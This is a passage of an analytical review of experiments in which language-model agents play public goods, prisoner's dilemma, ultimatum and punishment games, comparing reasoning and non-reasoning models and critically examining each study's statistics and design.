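The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones. The highest average among the reasoning models was 12.6 tokens, and the lowest among the ordinary models was 13.7. If o3-mini counts once, all three reasoning models ranked below all four ordinary ones. This would happen by chance one time in 35 if reasoning made no difference. But that calculation treats the models as independent, and all three reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in how OpenAI trained them could explain the difference.

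The claim that reasoning models become free-riders is weaker. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode, and at low effort it did so in 7% of decisions. Its agents settled on giving about half, which is a different failure from free-riding. The free-riding by o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini comes from one run each. The seven agents in a run influence one another, so a few early choices can decide the outcome for all of them. o1-mini is the only reasoning model that free-rode heavily across repeated runs.

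Cost explains the missing runs of o1-preview better than those of high-effort o3-mini. A run cost $55.49 with o1-preview but $8.39 with o3-mini, not much more than the $7.16 for GPT-4o, which had five runs. Four more o3-mini runs would have cost about $34.

The three settings of o3-mini come closest to varying reasoning while keeping the model fixed. Contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, contrary to what one would expect from the headline result. Earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0, mainly because the estimated losses from punishment grew. More reasoning seems to have made o3-mini's agents contribute and punish more, though the high-effort figures may reflect one unusual run.

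Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the rules to see whether their results held up. They did this only for Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, with one run for each change. Contributions in the table are percentages of the tokens each agent started with.

| Rules | Llama: contribution (%) | o1-mini: contribution (%) | o1-mini: free-riders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5 | 26.9 | 69.3 |
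| Pool multiplied by 1.2 | 93.7 | 19.8 | 76.2 |
| Pool multiplied by 2.5 | 94.0 | 7.1 | 90.5 |
| Punishment removes 1 token | 94.0 | 30.7 | 66.7 |
| Punishment costs 3 tokens | 92.3 | 16.7 | 81.9 |
| 10 tokens to start | 94.7 | 49.6 | 51.4 |
| 40 tokens to start | 85.8 | 15.1 | 81.9 |

Llama gave far more than o1-mini under every set of rules, so the contrast between these two models is fairly secure. Llama hardly reacted to incentives. With a multiplier of 1.2, full cooperation brings each agent only 4 extra tokens, yet Llama's agents still gave almost everything. GPT-4o Mini behaved similarly in the gossip game, where it kept helping even when future rewards were worth too little to justify it.

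The results for o1-mini vary more. It gave least when contributions were multiplied by 2.5, even though each contributed token then benefited the group most. With single runs, this could easily be noise. When agents started with 10 tokens, o1-mini gave half of them on average, which looks more like o3-mini's moderate giving than free-riding. It still counted as a free-rider in half of its decisions because the threshold stayed at 5 tokens.

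Wording also mattered for o1-mini. Its free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7% when the prompt described the game as a community project and invited agents to think about the community's success. This result again comes from one run, but a drop that large suggests free-riding is not a fixed trait of the model.

### Later models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of this game with newer models. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) adapts the same family of human experiments but adds managers and elections, so its results would not be directly comparable.

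*CoopEval*, which shares two authors with the original experiment, tests newer models in simpler games without sanctions. In games played only once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen3 model almost always refused to cooperate. Gemini refused with reasoning switched on or off, and the Qwen3 model is not a reasoning model, so newer models running without reasoning no longer tended to cooperate. The researchers speculate that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

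The instructions also differed, since *CoopEval* told its agents to maximize their own points while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. GPT-4o, which took part in both experiments, never free-rode in the game with sanctions but did so about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s three-player public goods game. *CoopEval*'s stated goal, single round and lack of sanctions could each have contributed to the difference. The difference is large enough that a model's record in one public goods game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

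Newer models did cooperate when they could agree on payments in advance. In *CoopEval*, agents proposed contracts under which players pay one another depending on what they do, then voted on which contract to use. Across four games, this brought average payoffs about 80% of the way from no cooperation to full cooperation, compared with 7% without any such arrangement. Like the rewards in the sanctioning institution, these payments only move points between players. But a contract fixes the payments before anyone acts, so the reward for cooperating doesn't depend on the other players' generosity afterwards.

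## Reasoning and non-reasoning versions compared in six games

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported an o1-mini agent's explanation that contributing nothing let it maximize its own payoff in the game with optional sanctions. But comparing o1-mini with Llama-3.3-70B can't show that reasoning was the cause, because different companies trained the two models in different ways. Li and Shirado (2025) made a closer comparison in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They took an ordinary model and a reasoning model from each of five makers and gave all ten the same six short games.

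Pairing removes only some of the differences between models. Li and Shirado assume that GPT-4o and o1 share much of their training data because OpenAI released both in the same year (May and December 2024). But o1 was also trained to produce long chains of thought, and that extra training may have changed its preferences as well as how long it thinks. The same problem affects Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B give the cleanest comparisons because each ran both with and without extended thinking.

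### Asking GPT-4o to reason

Li and Shirado first varied the amount of reasoning in a single model. In their public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and contribute either all of them or none. The pool is doubled and split equally among the four. A player always ends up with 50 more points by keeping the 100 than by contributing them, but each player finishes with 200 if all four contribute and 100 if nobody does. The prompt gives the player no goal and describes everything else, including "future interaction", as uncertain.

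Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing, and ran 100 trials for each number. With one step, it contributed in 96% of trials. Cooperation had already fallen by roughly 60% with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15. In another test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

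Differences in training can't explain these results, because the model stayed the same. But the instructions may have done more than add thinking time. A request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and when 96% of first answers are cooperative, almost any changed answer lowers cooperation. Li and Shirado could check this by giving the same instruction to a model that usually keeps its points.

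The change may have come about because GPT-4o, while reasoning, adopted a goal that the prompt hadn't given it. In a five-step example that Li and Shirado describe, its last step was to account for uncertainty and maximize self-interest, which nothing in the prompt had asked for. This explanation would fit GPT-4o's free-riding in *CoopEval*, where the instructions did tell it to maximize its own points.

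### Cooperation in the five pairs

The other two cooperation games have two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200. In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. Each version played each game 100 times. The table lists the ordinary version's result before the reasoning version's.

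| Pair | Average gift in the dictator game (%) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contributed in the public goods game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6 and 42.0 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Thinking | 47.3 and 29.7 | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8 and 27.6 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0 and 32.1 | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |
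| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50.0 and 9.9 | 100 and 0 | 64 and 0 |

The reasoning version was less cooperative in all 15 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. The two cleanest pairs gave the most different results. In the public goods game, thinking lowered Claude's contributions by 6 percentage points and reduced Qwen's to zero. Reasoning therefore does not always eliminate cooperation, and its effect must depend on something else in the model.

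A non-reasoning model isn't necessarily cooperative either. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas, where its gift would have doubled in value. It may have defected because that is the standard textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma, but Li and Shirado did not test this.

All 100 trials of each game used the same wording, so they don't show how much the results depend on it. In the four games with two options, Option A was always the cooperative or punishing choice. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked it in 396 of 400 trials, so a preference for the first option could have inflated its rates of cooperation and punishment. Such a preference can't explain the whole pattern, because the dictator game asks for a number instead of an option, and all five reasoning versions still gave less there than the non-reasoning versions.

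The paper takes its title from a 2012 experiment by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more. Later researchers have disputed that result. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models generous by default, while reasoning techniques carry over from games such as poker a habit of trying to beat opponents. They do not test this. A simpler guess is that reasoning training rewards models for finding the correct answer, and the correct answer in a textbook version of these games is to keep the points.

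### Is keeping the points a mistake?

A player that cares only about its own points and will play only once does best by keeping them, so the reasoning models may have solved the problem more accurately. We can't tell from the prompt, because it states neither the goal nor whether the players might play again. A model might contribute out of generosity or to encourage cooperation later.

De Melo and colleagues checked their prisoner's dilemma results with a harmony game, in which cooperating also gives the individual the best score. A selfish player who understands this game would cooperate, so it helps separate selfishness from a lack of understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time, while the older, non-reasoning Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o did so only about 60% of the time. Some of the older models' explanations show that they defected to match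 a partner they expected to defect, even though this lowered their own score.

The newer models cooperated when the incentives favoured it, which a general shift towards selfishness would not explain. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in age, size and training. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, these models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from training rather than from thinking longer about each choice.

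### Reasoning models in mixed groups

Repeated play is a harder test of whether keeping the points is wise, because a player who free-rides now can lose other people's contributions later. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 agents, in all five possible combinations, and ran each combination 100 times for ten rounds. After every round the agents learned what the others had done and that they would play again with the same group. They didn't know how many rounds there would be and could not punish one another.

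Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures make sense only as a group's combined gain on top of the points it received each round, because four players who never contributed would still keep 4,000 points between them over ten rounds. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group that always cooperated would gain 4,000. The GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of that and the o1 groups 19%. With the points received each round included, the totals are 7,932 and 4,740, so the GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as many points, although their gain was about five times as large.

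In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. In the first round, GPT-4o contributed about 95% of the time and o1 about 20%. The next table shows each agent's expected earnings in that round, calculated from those two rates.

| Agents in the group | Each GPT-4o | Each o1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-4o | 195 | – | 195 |
| 3 GPT-4o, 1 o1 | 157.5 | 232.5 | 176.3 |
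| 2 GPT-4o, 2 o1 | 120 | 195 | 157.5 |
| 1 GPT-4o, 3 o1 | 82.5 | 157.5 | 138.8 |
| 4 o1 | – | 120 | 120 |

An o1 agent's expected earnings are always 75 points higher than those of a GPT-4o agent in the same group. When o1 replaces one GPT-4o agent, it earns 37.5 points more than the agent it replaced, and each of the other three agents earns 37.5 points less. Comparing agents only within a group would always favor o1 and lead to an all-o1 group, which earns the least. In a group with two o1 agents, each o1 agent earns no more than a GPT-4o agent does in a group of four GPT-4o agents.

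The advantage then shrank as GPT-4o contributed less and less when playing with o1. Its decline was steeper in groups with more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed slightly more than they did among themselves. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%, so GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than o1's rose. GPT-4o agents could respond only by no longer contributing, which hurt the other GPT-4o agents as much as the free-riders.

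This is stronger evidence against o1 than its one-shot choices, because its groups could see that they were playing again and still earned only a fifth of the possible gain. The result covers only one pair of models, though. The Claude pair would be the natural next test, since thinking hardly changed how often Claude contributed.

### Newer models with thinking on and off

All the models in these six games date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Tests published in 2026 found much smaller differences between thinking and non-thinking versions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games that mostly lasted ten rounds. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking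 and 26.5% with it.

Affonso shuffled the names and order of the options, which controls for the preference for Option A. However, the models with hidden thinking switched off also wrote out reasons in their visible answers. If they were already reasoning there, switching on hidden thinking would make less difference.

*CoopEval* avoids that problem because Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had to give only its decision. The model defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning, so reasoning could not have reduced cooperation much there. *CoopEval* also tested both versions in games where cooperating could benefit a player. It rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

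| Arrangement | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 1.14 | 1.06 |

A payoff can exceed 1 under contracts because one player can pay another. The payoffs measure earnings against a mix of models rather than rates of cooperation, but they don't suggest that reasoning stopped Gemini from benefiting when cooperation was rewarded. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* found that thinking even made DeepSeek-V3.1 more helpful once gossip could affect its reputation.

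Switching reasoning off doesn't guarantee steady cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) includes runs in which models played four social dilemmas without explicit reasoning, with varying numbers of past rounds visible. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time in the public goods game, regardless of history length. But in one dilemma, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation rate was 0.7% with two rounds of history, 99.3% with three and 0% with five. With 80 rounds, it averaged 66.6% over three runs with a standard deviation of 46.9 points, which is about what two runs of full cooperation and one of none would give.

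The newer results suggest that incentives explain the drop in cooperation better than reasoning itself does. Reasoning reduced cooperation most in one-shot games where keeping the points earned the most and the non-reasoning version was generous. The exception is o1, which cooperated little even in repeated games. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the mixed-group experiment with newer pairs of models.

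### Punishing free-riders and punishing for others

Li and Shirado's other three games test whether a model will accept a loss to punish another player. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model part of 100 points, and if the model rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The model states the lowest offer it would accept, so a higher minimum means it is more willing to lose points to punish a stingy partner.

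In second-party punishment, the model has given its partner 50 points, which doubled to 100, and got nothing back. It can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, the model watches one player gain 30 points by making another lose 50, and can give up 6 points to take 30 from the player who gained. The table again lists the ordinary version first.

| Pair | Lowest acceptable offer (points) | Second-party punishment (%) | Third-party punishment (%) |
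|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 10.0 and 6.8 | 13 and 4 | 98 and 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Thinking | 9.2 and 7.6 | 100 and 74 | 100 and 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 10.0 and 21.9 | 90 and 79 | 95 and 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 20.1 and 22.1 | 92 and 74 | 97 and 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 27.5 and 21.2 | 96 and 57 | 100 and 59 |

All five reasoning versions punished less than their ordinary versions in the second-party game. In the ultimatum game, the OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reasoning versions would accept lower offers than their ordinary versions, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking required higher ones. The split was the same in the third-party game, where DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking punished every time and the other three reasoning versions punished less than their ordinary versions. Reasoning therefore reduced punishment for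 some makers and games but not all. DeepSeek-R1 was the oddest case because it never contributed to the public pool but always paid to punish someone who took from another player.

The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. In the second-party game, the partner has 200 points after keeping everything and would have had 150 after giving. A 30-point penalty leaves 170, so the partner still gains 20 points by keeping everything. In the third-party game, the same penalty exactly cancels the taker's gain. A model that calculates the payoffs therefore has a better reason to punish in the third-party game. All five reasoning versions punished more often as observers, but so did four of the five ordinary versions.

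These games fix the price of punishment, so they can't show whether reasoning makes a model weigh that price more carefully. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied the price in *Outraged AI*. In each of 60 trials, an observer with 10 points saw one player split 30 points with another. The splits ranged from 15 points each to 20 for the first player and 10 for the second. The observer could then reduce the first player's earnings to zero, at a price of between 0 and 9 points. They compared 1,017 people with 1,017 agents on each of four models, and gave each agent the age, gender and personality scores of one of the people.

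All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. On Liu and colleagues' measure of how much a higher price reduced punishment, people scored 0.286, o3-mini 0.229, DeepSeek-R1 0.182 and DeepSeek-V3 0.091. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, were closer to people on this measure than the other two, and R1's score was about twice V3's.

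Liu and colleagues were mainly interested in emotion. They asked observers to rate how pleasant and how intense their own feelings were before and after deciding. Unfair splits led to more negative ratings and more punishment. In a second experiment, agents punished less when they weren't asked about their feelings. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions.

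The second experiment supports only the weaker claim that asking a model how it feels about a split affects punishment. The question may prompt the model to treat fairness as what matters, without any intermediate emotional state. Liu and colleagues compared the feelings question with an arithmetic question, but they report that comparison only for people, not for the models.

Many of the same researchers later ran this game with newer models. The August 2026 version of *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares ten models with the same human baseline.

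| Player | Punished, across all 60 rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.3 |
| People | 35.1 |
| GPT-5 | 32.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.2 |

If a sixth of the splits are equal, as in the earlier experiment, an observer that punished every unfair split at any price would punish 83.3% of all splits. Qwen3-235B Instruct came within a percentage point of that rate, while the Thinking version often let unfair splits pass. These two versions are the closest thing to a pair in the table, and like the smaller Qwen pair, they indicate that thinking makes Qwen less ready to punish.

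Lei and colleagues argue that punishment peaks in models of middling ability and falls towards human levels in the strongest ones. The evidence for this is weak. They measure ability by scores on a hard exam, and those scores have a rank correlation of −0.56 with punishment. With ten models, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest exam scores but punished much less than DeepSeek-R1.

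Punishment rates also depend heavily on the setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet punished in 97% of Li and Shirado's third-party trials, where one player took points from another and the model had to give up 6 of its 100 points to punish. It punished in 36.3% of rounds in Lei and colleagues' study, where the offence could be as small as a 16–14 split and punishing could mean giving up 9 points out of 10. Lei and colleagues also told the agents to forget that they were AI models and to act out a person's values, so their results reflect how the models play a role as well as how they punish.

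## Fixed groups with fines, where punishment lowers contributions

In a fixed group, unlike a one-off game, a punished player stays and can contribute more in the next round, which is how punishment raises contributions among people. Two studies from 2026 ran this version of the public goods game with language models, and in both, contributions tended to fall when agents could punish. Both used the standard design from human experiments: four players, ten rounds, 20 tokens each, a return of 0.4 per token, and three tokens removed for each one spent on punishment.

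Punishment often lowers the earnings of human groups but rarely lowers their contributions. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment with 7,100 people and 360 versions of a public goods game. Punishment consistently raised contributions, while its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%.

Both 2026 studies use small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The largest has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

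### Contributions that match people only at the start

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) built a set of test games called SILICA and ran 12 models through it on one consumer graphics card. Eleven completed the public goods game, with 30 runs each. The human reference was an average contribution of 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last. A model counted as a match if the 90% confidence interval for its average lay entirely within 10 percentage points of the reference. The table shows contributions without punishment.

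| Player | First round (%) | Last round (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 |
| Phi-3 mini | 53 | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 54 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 |

Eight of the 11 models matched people in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, and three did not change.

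The first-round match between Qwen3-14B and people is only a match in averages. Qwen3-14B gave exactly half the endowment in every run, which is an obvious choice for an agent that knows nothing about the others. People average about half because some give a lot and others give little.

Only Qwen3-32B's contributions declined, and they started at the level where people's contributions usually end. The decline may also not have been a response to the other players. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating always gave the higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of the final ones. It may have been repeating a pattern from published experiments, in which players often defect at the end.

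The rules of the game do allow a human-like decline in contributions. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that bases its contribution on what the others gave, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

### Spending on punishment

Each agent could spend up to 10 tokens per round punishing each of the others. Final contributions were significantly lower with punishment than without it in four of nine models, in one case by 53% of the endowment, or almost 11 tokens. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished anyone, and they are probably not among the nine because their contributions never varied, which left the statistical test nothing to compare.

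Most of the other models punished readily. In the median model, agents bought punishment at least once in 97% of runs. Even infrequent punishment can produce a figure this high, because each run has 120 opportunities to punish (four agents, each with three possible targets, over ten rounds). If agents took each opportunity 3% of the time, about 97% of runs would contain some punishment.

Median spending on punishment was 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Those tokens removed another 7.5 from the agents punished, so punishment destroyed 10 tokens per agent per round. Full cooperation adds only 12, so a group that contributed everything and punished this much would earn 22 tokens per agent, barely more than the 20 it would earn if nobody contributed or punished.

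A larger model, GPT-4o, has shown a similar readiness to punish. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) let its agents pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had shared nothing. The agents punished every time until the researchers gave them different personalities. Gemini 1.5 Flash also punished in the donor game, in about one encounter in seven, and made its groups poorer.

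In SILICA, contributions tended to fall further in models that spent more on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models). Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents know how to use punishment but react to it in the opposite way to people. The correlation fits that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the punishment or the fall in contributions came first. If contributions fell for some other reason, agents that punish low contributors would also have spent more. The order of events within each run and a record of whom the agents punished could help separate the two explanations, but Bin Tareaf reports neither.

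### The same model in six sizes

Po Han Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026), the study that gave one sanction four different names, does record whom the agents punished. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 in six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and compared the models with the St. Gallen students in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment. In the last round, those students gave an average of 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

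| Parameters (billions) | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at all six model sizes. If punishment made no difference and the sizes were independent, all six would move in the same direction about one time in 32. The changes at 0.5 and 32 billion parameters are small enough to be noise, and Teo gives no margins of error for any of the six changes. The drops are much smaller than the largest one in SILICA. The closest human parallel is Athens, where contributions were also slightly lower with punishment.

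As in SILICA, contributions did not decline in the ordinary game. Averaged over all the settings Teo tried, they rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on the model's size. The students' contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

### Which players the agents punished

Teo measured targeting with a slope, which is the number of extra punishment points a player receives for each extra token it contributes. Suppose four players contribute 4, 8, 12 and 16 tokens and receive 6, 4, 2 and 0 points. Players receive two fewer points for every four extra tokens they contribute, so the slope is −0.5 and the group is punishing its low contributors. If the same players receive 0, 2, 4 and 6 points instead, the slope is +0.5 and the punishment is antisocial.

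The slope also shows whether punishment makes contributing worthwhile. Contributing one more token costs an agent 0.6 tokens, because 0.4 comes back. Each punishment point takes away 3 tokens, so at a slope of −0.2 that token saves exactly 0.6 tokens in fines. Contributing more therefore pays only if the slope is below −0.2.

| Parameters (billions) | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Cost of contributing one more token, with fines |
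|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 2.46 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 2.22 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 1.83 |
| 32 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The last column is calculated from the slopes over all rounds. For the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, punishment was antisocial and raised the payoff an agent lost by contributing to about three to four times that in the ordinary game. An agent that learned from its fines in these groups would learn to contribute less.

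Antisocial punishment can't explain the results at the other model sizes. Contributions fell most at 3 billion parameters, where agents punished high and low contributors about equally. At 32 billion, agents punished low contributors hard enough to make an extra contribution slightly profitable on average, yet contributions did not rise.

Among people, antisocial punishment is partly revenge. Teo tested for revenge by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it handed out in the next. The correlation was close to zero at every model size, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the slope was already above 1 in the first round, when no agent had yet been fined. Teo concludes that these agents punish the most conspicuous contributor by reflex.

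That account doesn't fit the 7-billion model, which punished low contributors in the first round and switched to antisocial punishment only later. Its later slope could also come from differences between groups. If some groups contributed more and punished everyone more, a regression pooling all groups would give a positive slope even if each group punished its lowest contributors hardest. Teo treats the targeting results as secondary because the slopes changed a lot when the wording changed.

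Another problem is that the program recorded zero whenever it could not find a number in an agent's written punishment decision, so the agents probably intended more punishment than it recorded. Teo argues that this hardly affects the slopes, but even random failures would pull them towards zero. If the program failed to read a random quarter of the answers, a true slope of 0.8 would appear as 0.6.

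### Why contributions did not rise

The agents may not have known when others fined them. In the contribution prompts that Teo prints, the history lists what the agent gave, what the others gave and what the agent earned. It does not include fines, and Teo prints no separate contribution prompt for the games with punishment. If the agents in those games read the same kind of history, they could see a fine only as an unexplained drop in earnings. They could hardly take revenge for it or work out that giving more would prevent the next one.

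Agents can react to punishment when they read about it, as the o1-mini agent did when it left the sanctioning institution. Teo's results are therefore only weak evidence that models can't learn from fines. A better test would tell each agent how many tokens it lost to punishment and what the punished players had contributed.

A simpler explanation for part of SILICA's results is that contributions were already near the maximum. Without punishment, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B gave 97% to 100% in the last round, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions, and anything that disturbed their play could only lower them. Teo's groups had more room to increase theirs. A rise of 12 tokens like the students' was impossible at nearly every size, but contributions could have risen by at least 4 tokens at all six sizes. The ceiling can therefore explain why contributions didn't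 rise as much as in St. Gallen, but not why they fell.

The fall may also have come from the text that introduces punishment. Teo's test of four names for the same sanction offers some evidence about this. At 32 billion parameters, none of the names raised contributions above the level without a sanction. The results for three other sizes were:

| Parameters (billions) | No sanction | Deduction | Punishment | Points | Fee |
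|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | 11.08 | 9.34 | 9.78 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | 12.57 | 13.07 | 16.03 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | 10.70 | 5.92 | 7.73 |

The figures for "deduction" are identical to those in Teo's main comparison, so that comparison seems to have used the same word. No name was consistently better or worse than the others. Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, not its name, lowers contributions.

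But the cost was the same under all four names, so it can't directly explain why contributions at 14 billion parameters ranged from 5.92 to 10.70. That 4.78-token gap is more than twice the 2.18 tokens by which punishment lowered contributions in the main comparison. Either the name's effect differs between model sizes, or the results vary a lot by chance. If chance is the reason, the drops of about 2 tokens are uncertain too. The direction of the effect looks more certain than the amount, because contributions were lower than without a sanction in 15 of the 16 combinations of name and model size.

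As in the donor game, a version in which punishment removes nothing would isolate the effect of the text.

### Wording, layout and answer order

Bin Tareaf tested how much such details matter in the games without punishment. Giving the agents different information or instructions, such as a selfish personality or a request to reason step by step, changed behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information in another form did so in only 8 of 71.

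Most changes to the form of the prompt had little effect, but a few had very large ones. Presenting an agent's personality as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to the public pool by 21 percentage points. In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two options lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

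Two models appear in both studies, with different results. Without punishment, Qwen2.5-7B gave 9.6 tokens in the last round of Bin Tareaf's game and 15.6 in Teo's, while Qwen2.5-14B gave 15.8 and 12.5. The larger model gave more than the smaller one in Bin Tareaf's game but less in Teo's. The rules and the endowment were the same, so the differences must come from the prompts, the settings or chance. The smaller model's 6-token difference between the studies is larger than any effect of punishment in Teo's main comparison.

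A single prompt is therefore a poor basis for measuring the effect of punishment. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) varies the wording of the rules and the position of sentences in the same four-player game, and checks how much the estimated effects stabilize as more versions are added.

### Whether larger models adapt

Teo argues that the agents are static, meaning they pick a level of giving that suits the type of game and don't revise it during play. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when the prompt announced the final round, it kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the temperatures Teo tried.

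Contributions can stay flat even when agents respond to one another. If every agent gives 3.2 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, the group settles at 3.2/(1 − 0.6) = 8 tokens and stays there. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would give, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in their average, which is close to the range for people. The smaller models Teo tested this way gave 0.12 to 0.34 tokens more.

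Larger models also respond to the end of a game and to what their partners do. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently punished defection by withdrawing cooperation. It cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after a partner had cooperated and in 4.5% after a partner had defected.

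But responding to partners is different from responding to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tested five newer models in a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. If everyone pays an equal share, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so paying is better for the group only if p is above one half.

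Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each paid about the same amount at every positive risk. Strong risk aversion could explain some of this, but every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when the risk was zero and the payments benefited nobody. In that case, Claude paid 20.9 units on average and Grok 4.20 paid 37.4.

The prompt did not give the players a goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units and Gemini's to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 units at a risk of 10%, although paying earned less on average than not paying. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which choice earned more, but their payments at low and high risk remained almost the same.

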